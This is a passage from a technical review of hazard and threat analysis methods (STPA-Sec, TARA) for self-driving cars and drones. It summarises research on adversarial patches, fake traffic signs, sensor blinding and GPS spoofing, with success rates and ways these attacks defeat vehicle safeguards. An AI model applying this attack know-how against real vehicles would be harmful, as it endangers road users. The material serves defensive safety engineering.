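The work is also hard to check because so little of it is public. The papers include two of the five constraints, one unsafe control action in full, and two or three of the 102 attack scenarios. They do not show how many scenarios lead to needless braking, or how many repeat the same chain with a different attack. The scenarios also leave out the attacker's position and signal strength, which Shimizu and colleagues set only when they place an attack in a particular driving situation. The 102 scenarios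 are therefore kinds of attack situation, each of which could produce many tests.

The identification of scenarios, which the 2022 report describes as exhaustive, is exhaustive only for the attacks that the group had collected. STPA gives some assurance that the analyst has considered each command in each of four ways, but not that researchers have discovered every way to deceive a lidar.

Members of the group later gave attacks a larger role in the method. In *An Extended STAMP/STPA Including Sensor Node Security for Automotive*, Mori and colleagues (2024) derive loss scenarios from STPA and threat scenarios from known attacks on each sensor, classified by the attacks' characteristics. They then link the two sets and decide which combinations to simulate first. They tried this on emergency braking too.

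### Deriving threats automatically

Dantas, Barner and colleagues (2022), in *Technical Report*, used a different method to derive attacks from a safety analysis and automated much of the work. They studied Apollo, open-source driving software that companies have used in autonomous taxis and buses. They read its code and built a model with 61 components and the messages that pass between them. Apollo's components publish messages under named topics, such as the list of obstacles, and any other component can subscribe to those topics.

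For the safety analysis, they identified four hazards using the risk assessment in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions, and then used STPA to find 21 loss scenarios. In their worked example, the hazard is an unintended distance between the car and other objects. The planning component sends an erroneous trajectory to the control component, which may then brake too weakly to avoid a collision. They record this scenario in four fields:

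- **Source:** planning
- **Target:** control
- **Message:** trajectory
- **Failure mode:** erroneous

A program can turn these fields into threats. The assets to protect are the two components, the hardware they run on and the message. If the failure mode is "erroneous", their integrity needs protection, and if it is "loss", their availability does. Each property corresponds to threats in STRIDE, a Microsoft list of six threat types that includes spoofing, tampering and denial of service. Attackers violate the integrity of a component by tampering with it, and the integrity of a message by spoofing it. A safety engineer who writes "erroneous trajectory" has therefore supplied most of the information needed to identify the threat, without thinking about attackers. The derivation cannot produce threats to confidentiality, because a data leak does not cause a collision.

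The program, called LAUFEN, then looks for paths by which an attacker could carry out each threat. It treats every public interface, including the cameras, lidar, radar and GPS, as open to an outside attacker. Anything that receives data from an open element is also reachable, and the attacker can corrupt any topic that receives data from a reachable input. LAUFEN found 152 paths for outside attackers in about a second. Of these, 110 start at a sensor, including 27 at the lidar. The program found another 94 paths for attackers already inside the system, who can alter messages between components.

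One path led to a weakness that Dantas and colleagues had not seen in earlier research. Apollo's traffic light component gets information from cameras and roadside transmitters. In the code, a valid roadside message overwrites the camera result, so a forged message could send the car through a red light. Shimizu and colleagues could not have found this weakness because their method began with attacks that others had already published.

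A path in LAUFEN shows only that false data could travel from one place to another. Because the model describes how the components are connected but not how they behave, it cannot show whether a laser could create an obstacle that Apollo's lidar software would accept, or whether the planner would brake for it. A printed patch, a projected image and a corrupted video signal all enter at the camera and follow the same path, although the first two need no access to the car's wiring. Dantas and colleagues also concentrate on spoofing and tampering, and do not pursue availability, the category in their scheme that would cover jamming.

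They argue that their security analysis is complete with respect to safety because every loss scenario has a corresponding threat. That holds for the 21 loss scenarios they found, but any cause the STPA missed will also be missing from the threats. Shimizu and colleagues rely on the attack literature instead, so the two methods miss different things and would work well together. LAUFEN could show where data from a spoofed lidar go, and a catalogue like Mitsubishi's could list what an attacker can make the lidar report.

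### Why the standards left a gap

Both groups had to combine safety and security methods themselves because the car industry's standards divide hazards by cause. Suppose a lidar misses a pedestrian. If its detector has lost sensitivity, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a study of faults in sensors that observe the surroundings, assigns the problem mainly to ISO 26262. If particles in the air scattered the light, the study assigns it to ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but not well enough. If someone blinded the lidar with a laser, the security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, would apply. STPA would record the same missing brake command in all three cases.

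The boundary is especially awkward for attacks that never touch the car. A table in the introduction to ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), assigns causes of hazards to standards. ISO 21448 itself covers shortcomings in artificial intelligence and effects of the vehicle's surroundings, such as passive infrastructure and electromagnetic interference. The table assigns any "Attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434, and the scope of ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats.

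An adversarial patch fits several of these descriptions because it is part of the surroundings, exploits a weakness in a learned recogniser, and was placed deliberately. ISO 21448 applies when a camera misreads a road sign faded by sunlight, but not when a patch causes the same misreading. Likewise, the standard covers stray radio interference but not jamming.

ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks but is mostly about how a company manages risk. ISO's summary of the standard, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), describes it as technology-agnostic and focused on processes. Shimizu and colleagues reasonably conclude that its contents do not deal with specific threats such as sensor attacks, but a manufacturer following it can still list the camera as an asset and an adversarial patch as a threat. Dantas and colleagues use the standard's vocabulary and count sensors among the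 public interfaces.

The standard does not supply a way to trace a false reading through to the brakes. Its threat analysis and risk assessment, or TARA, starts from assets. In *Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment (TARA) Analysis of an Autonomous Emergency Braking*, Della Monica, Munjal and colleagues (2025) applied TARA to an emergency brake. They entered its components and connections into a software tool, which generated a list of threats. They then sorted the threats by STRIDE type and scored their impact and feasibility. In this procedure, the danger to a pedestrian appears as an impact score attached to a threat, and the analyst does not have to say which brake command goes wrong or in what situation. Della Monica and colleagues also say that the standards they reviewed do not fully account for the external environment.

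According to *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German study that applied STPA to an autonomous vehicle, ISO 21448 names STPA as a way to find the circumstances that trigger a hazard and illustrates it in an annex. The standard does not cover attacks. Shimizu and colleagues therefore borrowed its improvement process, in which engineers identify hazardous scenarios, evaluate them and modify the design, and added attacks to it.

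They worked from a 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 and a 2020 draft of ISO/SAE 21434. The finished standards, ISO 21448 (June 2022) and ISO/SAE 21434 (August 2021), kept the same division, and both are still in their first editions. A revision of ISO 21448 began on 14 October 2025, according to DIN's *Road vehicles* project page, and it reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. ISO's listed scope for the draft still excludes cybersecurity threats, but it repeats the 2022 wording exactly, so the committee may not have revised it yet.

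Newer guidance from BSI, *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation*, covers safety and outlines cybersecurity considerations for cars at automation levels 3 and 4, which drive themselves under certain conditions. Emergency braking in a car with a human driver falls below those levels.

The security standard will probably change more slowly. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025), a co-convener of the responsible working group, expected work on the second edition to start in 2026 and last at least three years. The listed plans include more guidance and at least two worked examples of TARA, but no change in scope.

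## Analysing adversarial patches and altered road objects

Shimizu and colleagues included patches, altered road markings and projected images in their catalogue of camera attacks because other researchers had already published them. Ghosh (2024), in *Cyber-physical Security Analysis of Teleoperated Autonomous Road Vehicles*, arrived at a similar list by treating road objects as part of the system and looking for ways each part could go wrong. Much of this doctoral dissertation, from the University of Michigan-Dearborn, concerns cars that a remote operator can drive, but one part applies STPA-Sec to a self-driving car's camera-based object classifier. Ghosh also ran a TARA on the classifier, so the two methods can be compared directly.

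### Hazards of a camera classifier

The classifier receives processed camera images and labels the objects on and near the road. Ghosh states its purpose, method and goal in the form that STPA-Sec prescribes: it classifies the objects around the car, by means of a camera and AI-based algorithms, so that the car can drive within the traffic rules. The eight losses range from death and injury to lower sales and lost investment, and the last two are identical entries for lost intellectual property. Three hazards lead to these losses:

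- **H-1.** The car does not stop or manoeuvre appropriately when an object is in its path.
- **H-2.** The car reacts to an object in its path that does not exist or is insignificant.
- **H-3.** Outsiders can see details of the design or implementation.

H-1 covers hidden objects and H-2 covers phantom ones. The word "insignificant" usefully extends H-2 to real but harmless objects that the classifier mistakes for hazards, such as a plastic bag labelled as a rock.

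However, both hazards concern objects in the car's path, and a stop sign stands beside the road. If someone alters the sign and the car drives through an empty junction, neither hazard has occurred, although obeying traffic rules is the classifier's stated goal. Adding a hazard such as "the car enters a junction without right of way" would close this gap. H-1 and H-2 also describe what the car does, whereas Leveson and Thomas say a hazard should describe its state, so they overlap with the unsafe commands that the analyst is supposed to derive from them.

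### Guide words from information security

Ghosh replaced the control structure with a map of software services, which are small programs that publish results for other programs to use. The map includes driving features such as a highway autopilot, services such as object detection and motion planning, and resources such as cameras, memory and data buses. Ghosh then added a category for the car's physical interactions with its surroundings. The road objects entry in this category covers everything the car may encounter in its operational design domain (the conditions in which it is meant to drive itself).

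Ordinary STPA would now examine each command. Ghosh takes each element of the map instead and applies guide words based on confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three properties that information security traditionally protects. Integrity has two columns, one for content and one for timing. The results for three elements are as follows:

| Element | Confidentiality | Integrity: content | Integrity: timing | Availability |
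|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object classifier | Sends labels to services that have not subscribed (H-3) | Labels an object wrongly (H-1, H-2) | Labels it late (H-1) or early (H-2) | Provides no labels (H-1) |
| Camera | No entry | Provides corrupted images (H-1, H-2) | Provides images late (H-1), or so early that the classifier misses them (H-1, H-2) | Provides no images (H-1) |
| Road objects | No entry | Have the wrong appearance (H-1, H-2) | No entry | Cannot be seen (H-1) |

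Three of STPA's four types of unsafe control action have a counterpart here, but the fourth, which concerns duration, does not. This omission matters for a camera, because a classifier may recognise a cyclist for half a second and then stop detecting her, and the car may release its brake.

The empty timing cell for road objects is also questionable. In the dissertation's introduction, Ghosh cites researchers who manipulated Tesla's Autopilot by projecting light onto the road for a split second. An object that appears too briefly for a person to notice, but long enough for a camera to record, would belong in that cell.

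### Six causes at the object and the lens

To find causes, Ghosh uses a "what and how" method. The "what" list has 13 things that can make an interaction insecure, such as a service interface, an optical effect or on-board communication. The "how" list has nine classes of vulnerability, including network, memory, database, logic, human and cyber-physical. For each insecure element, the analyst names a cause and assigns it to one or more of these classes. If a classifier provides no labels, for example, an attacker may have blocked its service interface through a weakness in the network, the operating system or a running process.

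The dissertation gives 27 causal factors as examples. The first 21 concern software services, and the other six explain how a road object comes to have the wrong appearance:

| Factor | Cause | Class of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| CF22 | Physical damage to the object | Cyber-physical |
| CF23 | Physical damage to the camera lens | Cyber-physical |
| CF24 | Altered appearance, for example through tape, paint or a mask | Cyber-physical, logic |
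| CF25 | Artificial projection on the object | Cyber-physical |
| CF26 | Projection on the camera lens | Cyber-physical |
| CF27 | Adversarial image | Cyber-physical, logic |

Damage to an object (CF22) can occur without an attacker. STPA-Sec is designed so that a stop sign hit by a reversing lorry and one bent by a vandal produce the same entry.

Damage to the lens and projection onto it (CF23 and CF26) leave the object unchanged, so they would fit better as causes of corrupted camera images, for which the dissertation lists none. The placement affects the remedy because a carmaker can design a car to check its own lens but cannot control the condition of a sign.

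Altered appearance (CF24) and adversarial images (CF27) overlap, since an adversarial patch on a sign is also an alteration. They are best distinguished by whether the attacker calculated the pattern to exploit a learned recogniser. Tape over half a sign, by contrast, might also confuse a human driver. Ghosh assigns both factors to the logic class as well as the cyber-physical one, because the recogniser's weakness contributes to the error.

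Projection onto an object (CF25) has only the cyber-physical label, which is defensible because a projected pedestrian looks like a pedestrian, and a better single-image recogniser would still classify it as one.

None of the six published causes is listed under the entry for road objects that cannot be seen, although this is the most direct form of a hidden object and several of the causes could produce it. A patch that makes a pedestrian vanish from the classifier's output therefore has to go under "wrong appearance", next to patches that change one sign into another.

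### The same classifier under TARA

Ghosh's TARA of the classifier starts from seven assets, all on board the car: the camera's vision, the raw image, the image in transit, the processing hardware, the image-processing code, the classification code and the interface between these two programs. Combining the assets with the STRIDE threat types gave 23 threats. The published attack paths for the camera are a sticker on the lens, a remote attack on its automatic controls and a remote light that causes lens flare.

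None of these paths alters a road object, yet Ghosh uses tape on a traffic sign as the example of an easy attack when explaining how to rate feasibility. Ghosh evidently knew of the attack while doing the TARA, but the sign was not an asset and had no row of its own. In the STPA-Sec model, the sign is part of an element, so the analyst has to consider how it could look wrong or disappear.

A TARA can include attacks on road objects, as Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) show in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*. They combine a TARA with the hazard analysis and risk assessment of ISO 26262, rather than using STPA, to examine camera perception in cars at automation level 3 or above. Their three assets are all inside the car: the integrity of sensor data, the behaviour of the neural network and its outputs. Their threats include a crafted object placed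 in the scene and a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network detect an empty road, and they rate both risks as high. Ghosh's conclusion that ISO/SAE 21434 is meant for electrical and electronic assets, and not for things in the car's surroundings, is true of Ghosh's asset list but not of the threats a TARA can include.

An asset-based analysis can therefore cover the roadside if the analyst thinks to include it. Ghosh's model has the advantage of prompting the analyst to do so. The size of this advantage is unclear because one person carried out both of Ghosh's analyses and could transfer ideas between them.

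Pavlitska and colleagues start from five known weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation, high computing demands, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. This leads them to a threat that Ghosh's examples omit, in which an attacker uses flickering lights to slow perception down. Ghosh attributes late labels only to software problems, such as a busy service interface. The tables by Pavlitska and colleagues have no entry for a cracked lens, which is not a weakness of the network.

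The safety half of their analysis also comes closer to the car's behaviour. One hazard is a failure "to brake or steer in time" because perception responds late, and another is a false obstacle that triggers a wrong manoeuvre. But they draw no control structure, and their safety goal for adversarial inputs is a robust perception model, which is a property of the network. STPA would derive a constraint on the vehicle, which designers could also meet in ways other than making the model more robust.

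Some of Pavlitska and colleagues' ratings conflict with STPA's worst-case rule. They judge the insertion of an implausible object to have low feasibility because it is "detectable if monitored", which assumes monitoring that a particular car may lack. They acknowledge that they assigned the risk levels by their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts.

Ghosh sees risk ratings as an advantage of the standard, since STPA-Sec provides none. The dissertation then combines the two methods, using STPA-Sec to find causes and a modified TARA to score them.

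### From a wrong label to a wrong command

Ghosh's STPA-Sec analysis links insecure elements directly to hazards. "Incorrectly classified object" leads to H-1 and H-2, with no brake or steering command in between. The analysis therefore omits the circumstances that make an error dangerous, such as whether a missed car is parked in a side street or stopped in the lane ahead.

The table below supplies the missing steps for five of the six causes. It is an illustration and not part of the dissertation.

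| Cause | Classifier's output | Process model | Unsafe control action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF27: adversarial pattern on the back of a stopped lorry | Empty road | The lane is clear | Missing: no brake command while the lorry is within stopping distance | H-1 |
| CF24: paint on a stop sign | A stop sign, but only at close range | No stop is required, until the car is near the line | Mistimed: the brake command comes when the car can no longer stop at the line | The car enters the junction, which neither H-1 nor H-2 covers |
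| CF25: pedestrian projected onto the road | A pedestrian | Someone is in the lane | Wrongly given: hard braking with traffic close behind | H-2 |
| CF22: broken barrier across a closed lane | Open road | The lane continues | Wrongly given: a steering command towards the barrier | H-1 |
| CF26: light on the lens while the car brakes for a cyclist | A cyclist, then nothing | The cyclist has gone | Wrong duration: the brake releases while the cyclist is still ahead | H-1 |

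A simulation supports the second row. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025) changed the texture of a stop sign in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, and found that this could delay the car's automatic braking for the sign.

Writing out the commands also reveals more possible remedies. Ghosh proposes a firewall for network vulnerabilities, access control for memory, encrypted messages for databases and a robust algorithm for logic, but omits detailed mitigations because the work focuses on threat analysis. Ghosh proposes no mitigation for the cyber-physical class, so the four of the six causes that belong only to that class have no countermeasure. The other two have only the robust algorithm. Once the unsafe command is written as "no braking before the stop line", a designer can also consider a map of stop signs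 or a lower approach speed at junctions.

### Tests on production cars

An attack scenario of this kind is physically possible only if the pattern works on a camera outdoors and on software that the attacker has probably never seen. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested published attacks under these conditions on four production cars. Only two of the 30 attack combinations succeeded (6.67%).

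A major reason appears to be a design feature called spatial memorisation. Once a car has recognised a sign, it stores the sign for that stretch of road, even if the camera loses sight of it. To hide a sign, an attacker therefore has to defeat the recogniser throughout the approach, but a fake sign needs to succeed only briefly. Suppose, for simplicity, that a car makes 20 independent attempts to recognise a sign, and one success is enough. A patch with a 95% chance of defeating each attempt would hide the sign for the whole approach only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A fake sign with a 5% chance of being recognised on each attempt would register 64% of the time.

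The tests took place in daylight at 5 mph, and the researchers recorded which sign the car displayed but not how it drove. The low success rate applies to attacks that existed at the time, most of them developed against academic models.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, obtained a very different result with fake signs. They used a text-to-image model to make patterns that resemble logos or street art but that a recogniser classifies as traffic signs. On a sunny afternoon, they drove two production cars of leading brands past the patterns ten times for each scenario, while an experimenter in the back seat watched the displays. After each run, they moved the car away and made sure the sign had cleared from its memory. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing"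 sign in 97% of runs.

These results are compatible with the earlier failures because Ma and colleagues tested only fake signs, which memorisation favours, and because their patterns work on a wider range of recognisers. In a digital comparison with 1,000 test images, an older attack fooled the model it was designed for 98.6% of the time but averaged 17.0% across eight models, compared with 82.7% for the new attack. Memorisation can also make up for weak performance in the dark. The fake stop sign succeeded in 85.4% of observations on sunny days and 47.8% at night, but Ma and colleagues calculate that a car with this kind of memory would still register it every time.

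People were harder to fool. Of 121 participants, 21% thought a pattern contained a real sign, while 90% thought so of a genuine sign, and 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life. A driver would therefore often have reason to overrule the car. As in the earlier study, the road tests measured what the car displayed. A false speed limit leads to an unsafe command only if the car adjusts its speed to the signs it reads.

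For drones, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) tested printed patches using 7,351 frames of aerial video from a car park and a side street. The patches weakened vehicle detection in both places, but the effect varied widely with the vehicle and the light. The type of patch that worked best in digital tests was not the most effective outdoors, so a ranking from digital tests alone could mislead an analyst. The study measured the detector's confidence, not whether a drone would lose its target or abandon its mission.

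### Whether a detection error changes the driving

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested how attacks that hide stop signs from object detectors affect tracking, planning and control. They printed full-size signs carrying three published attacks, filmed them at the roadside along the direction of travel from 45 down to 4 metres away, and measured how often four object detectors recognised them. They then used these detection rates in a simulated car with an object tracker, the lane-following planner from Apollo and controllers that included one from OpenPilot, a production-grade driver-assistance system. The car approached at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed.

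The most effective attack had a success rate of 71.2% against its detector. In the full system, no attack ever made the car run the stop sign. The attacks worked mainly at long range, where the car did not yet need to act. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to brake, and at 15 to 20 metres from the sign, one detector still recognised the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames. The tracker always registered the sign before the car reached its braking distance.

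The 71.2% figure also overstates the attack's effect. It is the average share of missed detections over nine distance bands, and this detector never recognised even the untouched sign beyond 20 metres. The untouched sign would score about 66% by the same calculation.

Wang and colleagues dropped detections at random to match the measured rates, which may have made the simulated car look safer than it would be. Random dropping spreads the misses out, and a tracker would find it harder to bridge the gap if a real patch caused many misses in a row. When they redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking distance and the apparent size of the sign at each point, the rate of violations rose by around 70%.

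Whether a fake sign works also depends on range. In Ma and colleagues' simulations, their fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while older patterns never did. The simulated car recognised the older patterns only at short range, too late to affect its decision. In a separate outdoor comparison using a single object detector, one of the older patterns worked only from about 15 metres, while the new one worked from up to 30 metres. An attack scenario that includes "the camera misidentifies the sign" therefore needs to specify a distance and a speed so that analysts can determine which command follows.

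Newer driving systems, in which a learned model plans the path itself, have fewer intermediate stages to absorb an error. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested simulated physical patches on several such planners using recorded drives. On one drive, the driving score of the most resistant planner fell by 10.2%. The patches on that drive mainly caused frontal collisions and never made a car leave the road or drive the wrong way. Across a larger set of drives, another planner's score fell by at most 3.3%, although digital attacks that directly altered the camera image degraded its driving badly.

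Other experiments did change the steering. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) reports that Sato and colleagues showed that patterns on the road surface can push a vehicle using automated lane centring out of its lane within a driver's reaction time. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers programmed a physical test vehicle to go straight and showed it a sequence of patches on a phone screen. The vehicle steered left, straight and right as the patches directed, and completed the sequence in both test environments.

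These differences arise partly from what happens to the model's output before it reaches the wheels. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on three complete, unmodified driving programs from a public competition in CARLA. Patches on the road stopped the car with all three programs. The attackers knew the learned model in detail, and the scene's lighting did not affect the simulated patches, so a printed version would probably be less reliable.

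Their steering patches, tested on a straight road and a right turn, misled the learned models, but at first the cars still held their course. One program, TCP, has a rule that compares the planned path with the next GPS waypoint on the route and steers towards the waypoint if the two differ too much. When Wong and colleagues switched this rule off, the attack pushed the car out of its lane. A second program, NEAT, has a similar rule, but switching it off was not enough, probably because the controller that converts the planned path into steering commands smoothed out the error.

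An STPA control structure should therefore include such rules and controllers as separate boxes, since each can stop a false label from becoming an unsafe command. Wong and colleagues calculate that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. This protection depends on a correct GPS position, which their attacker could not falsify.

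## Analysing GPS spoofing of drones

Drones depend on satellite positioning even more than cars do. *Tractor Beam* (Noh, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) reports that the autopilot on most consumer drones will not start without it, because the drones' other sensors cannot estimate position and velocity accurately enough.

Carter and colleagues concluded from their STPA-Sec analysis of a small reconnaissance drone that the mission could survive the loss of the GPS signal. That conclusion does not hold when the signal is present but false.

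### The War Room and the ranked losses

In Young and Leveson's version of STPA-Sec, analysts can work on their own. Carter and colleagues instead begin with a structured discussion among the mission's stakeholders, which they call the War Room. In their example, a drone films an area for a military commander. Two commanders, two system designers and an analyst took part in the discussion. They agreed on a description of the mission and the drone, and the commanders defined success and failure. The analyst then asked what the others would do if the drone lost some of its functions.

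Success meant a clear, continuous video feed of the area, whatever it showed. Failure meant missing a real threat there. If the drone could collect no pictures, the commanders would have to get the information some other way, perhaps by sending troops. The discussion produced three losses, in order of priority:

- **L1.** Loss of people, equipment or other resources because information is wrong or missing.
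- **L2.** Loss of classified or sensitive technology, knowledge or systems.
- **L3.** Loss of valuable equipment, personnel or civilians because of a loss of control over the system.

The drone itself matters little in this ranking because it is small and its mission is local. The analysts then defined three hazards:

| Hazard | Worst-case conditions | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| H1: absence of information | An imminent threat goes undetected | L1 |
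| H2: wrong or inaccurate information | The commander misjudges what the threat is | L1 |
| H3: loss of control in an unacceptable area | The drone comes down in enemy territory with little damage | L2, L3 |

Light damage is the worst case for H3 because the enemy then gets a working drone. H1 and H2 concern what the commander knows, so a drone that flies perfectly can still be in a hazardous state.

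The control structure has five levels: the mission plan, the operator, the autopilot, the servos and camera, and the physical environment. The first four issue commands, while the environment only disturbs them. A false satellite signal would come from the environment and reach the autopilot as feedback.

### Lost GPS and false GPS

The designers told the War Room that losing GPS would compromise the mission but not necessarily end it, because inertial navigation would take over, whereas losing the video feed would end it immediately. Carter and colleagues therefore gave top priority to the integrity of the video feed, but they did not study how to protect it.

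This is a reasonable answer to a lost signal, because the receiver stops reporting a position and the autopilot can switch to its backup. A spoofed receiver keeps reporting positions, so nothing triggers the switch.

The backup also has limits when the signal really is lost. Software integrates the inertial unit's measured acceleration twice to get a position, so a constant acceleration error b grows into a position error of ½bt² after time t. With an illustrative uncorrected error of 0.05 m/s², the estimate is off by 2.5 metres after ten seconds and 90 metres after a minute. That could be too much for a drone that has to film a particular building.

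Losing GPS may also have contributed to a fatal accident. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) reports that an S-100 drone hit its control vehicle during a test flight in South Korea in 2012, killing one person and injuring two. *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026) mentions a suspicion that GPS jamming caused a drone crash with casualties in 2012, apparently the same crash.

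False GPS also undermines the decision to put the video first, because protecting the video's integrity would not stop a drone from filming the wrong village when its reported position is wrong. Every frame would be genuine and the feed would never break, so the mission would meet the commanders' test of success even though the commander had pictures of the wrong place. This is H2, and it leads to L1, the loss that the stakeholders ranked highest.

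Carter and colleagues could hardly have drawn their conclusion about GPS from the commands they published. Their table covers four mission-planning commands: designating the area of interest, specifying the target, choosing the type of intelligence and setting the rules of flight. A commander can make all four decisions before take-off, without any feedback from the drone's GPS. The conclusion therefore comes from the designers' answer in the War Room, not from an analysis of what the autopilot might do.

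### The longer versions of the analysis

A fuller table appeared the same year in a project report by Horowitz, Beling and colleagues (2017), *Security Engineering*. It lists 19 control actions, including those of the operator, the autopilot and the drone's components. The table links one of the autopilot's actions, "Determine orientation and location", to all three hazards in all four columns.

GPS spoofing belongs in this entry of the table, but the entry adds little. Its cells read "Same as above" or "Same as left", so it does not distinguish an autopilot with no position from one with a false position. A mistake in determining location should be listed as a cause of a wrong command, such as a turn in the wrong direction, because determining a location is not itself a command.

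The report gives constraints for seven of the 19 control actions, none of them at the operator or autopilot level. One constraint requires the control surfaces to move only on authentic commands from the flight control system. A spoofed drone can satisfy this constraint while flying into enemy territory, because the commands still come from its own autopilot.

In *MISSION AWARE*, Bakirtzis, Carter and colleagues (2017) revised the judgement about GPS and named both the GPS and the camera as critical, because the commander has to know where each picture comes from. They then searched public databases of vulnerabilities and attack patterns for entries that matched the drone's components, and traced the matches up to the losses.

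For the GPS unit, the search found two software flaws in Android, which they kept as a precaution in case a badly configured drone shared them. Neither flaw involves a false signal. They traced the flaws through the flight control system to H3, and then to L2 and L3. They left out the path from a wrong location through H2 to L1, although it was their reason for calling GPS critical.

The stakeholders also considered denial-of-service attacks the most likely threat, since an enemy would have little time to learn of the mission and prepare anything elaborate. This is a fair reason to think a spoofing attack aimed at this drone is unlikely, but it doesn't apply to false signals that someone is already transmitting in the area for other reasons.

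*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) includes an attack tree with a path in which spoofed GPS gives a drone the wrong location and its camera then fails to focus on or aim at the target. The accompanying assessment rates the feasibility of attacking the drone as high and the potential impact as major, but does not identify the command that goes wrong.

### Other security analyses of drones

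*A STPA-Sec Case Study* (Sayers, Feighery and Span, 2020) applies STPA-Sec to a notional small drone. According to the abstract, two United States Air Force Academy cadets did the work during a semester, with guidance from their instructor and from sessions with drone operators and other experts. They derived security requirements for the drone's functions, considerations for its design and specification criteria for its architecture, all early in the life cycle, when designers have the most options. The abstract doesn't name any sensor or attack, so the scenarios may or may not have included GPS spoofing. Span's later dissertation, *Eliciting Cybersecurity Goals for Cyber-Physical System Conceptual Design* (Span, 2025), covers the same early stage of design.

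Howard (2019), from the University of Southampton, gives a more detailed analysis. *A rigorous tool-supported methodology for assuring the security and safety of cyber-physical systems* extends STPA with a model of likely adversaries and a formal model that software can check. In one of its two case studies, operators send flight plans to a ground station, which checks them and directs several drones. Howard examined 12 commands and reports and found 32 ways they could be hazardous. Howard then identified four types of adversary, from nation states to people whose radio equipment accidentally causes interference, and 19 attack sequences between them.

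None of the 19 involves a false satellite signal, even though Howard gives the nation state access to every point of attack in the model. In the closest one, activists impersonate the drones and send false location reports to the ground station. Howard proposes attaching a unique token to every genuine report, but a drone with a spoofed receiver would attach a valid token to a false position.

Howard also lists "Aircraft incorrectly reports location" as a hazard, which covers spoofing in principle. The resulting requirement is that aircraft must report accurate, regular location data. Like the boat navigation module, the drone cannot meet this requirement if it cannot tell that its position is false. Another requirement is that the drone should try to complete its route and return home if someone jams the command link. This could make matters worse, because a drone with a false position may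 fly somewhere else.

The gap probably comes from the control structure diagram, which shows the operators, the ground station, the drones and what passes between them. A drone's process model includes its current location, but the diagram omits the satellites that supply that location. An analyst who marks points of attack on such a diagram will tend to find attacks on the messages between the components shown.

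SESAME's *Safety-Security Co-Engineering Framework* (2022), by the University of Hull and the Greek research centre FORTH, combines fault trees with attack trees and does not use STPA. Its case study concerns a crop-spraying drone that might spray a person with pesticide. The drone has a GPS receiver, but the security analysis concentrates on the radio protocol between the drone and its ground station.

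The safety analysis sets navigation errors aside because they would matter only if the drone kept spraying while returning to base. But a false position could also cause the same hazard during normal work. The drone could spray a footpath because its process model places it over the vines, without anyone tampering with the radio link.

More recent work on drone security often uses other methods. *xT-STRIDE threat model for unmanned air vehicle security* (Yerden, Senol and colleagues, 2025) builds on STRIDE. *Vulnerabilities Analysis and Secure Controlling for Unmanned Aerial System Based on Reactive Synthesis* (2024) addresses GPS spoofing by generating a controller from formal rules and adding a monitor that detects violations during flight. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025) applies STPA to electric aircraft that take off vertically, but for safety rather than security.

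### A drone that drifts while holding position

In an illustrative scenario not taken from any of these studies, a drone hovers over an assigned point to film a building. A no-fly zone begins 50 metres to the west. A false signal makes the drone's reported position drift east at 1 m/s.

The autopilot responds as it would to wind, by flying west. If it compensates fully, the reported position stays at the assigned point while the drone moves away. Measuring distances eastwards from that point,

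reported position = true position + false offset

0 = x(t) + (1 m/s) · t

so x(t) = −(1 m/s) · t. After a minute, the drone is 60 metres west of its point and 10 metres inside the forbidden area.

| Time | False offset | True position | Reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | None | At the assigned point | At the assigned point |
| 10 s | 10 m east | 10 m west | At the assigned point |
| 50 s | 50 m east | 50 m west, at the boundary | At the assigned point |
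| 60 s | 60 m east | 60 m west, inside the forbidden area | At the assigned point |

The unsafe control action is "The autopilot commands flight to the west while the drone is at its assigned point and a forbidden area lies to the west". It is of the "wrongly given" type. The false belief is that the drone has drifted east of its point. In Carter and colleagues' terms, the command leads to H3 when the drone crosses the boundary. It may lead to H2 sooner, when the camera shows a neighbouring building while the display still gives the original coordinates.

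The opposite deception causes the autopilot to omit a needed command. If the reported position stays fixed while wind pushes the drone west, the autopilot detects no error and lets the drone drift. An analyst who records only "GPS is spoofed" would not distinguish the two cases.

Suppose the designers added a check that rejects any position more than 5 metres from the one reported a second earlier. The check would never reject a position, because the reported position would move only 1 metre between readings even if the autopilot did not react, and hardly at all once the autopilot compensates. The check limits how fast an error can grow, but the total error can still become large.

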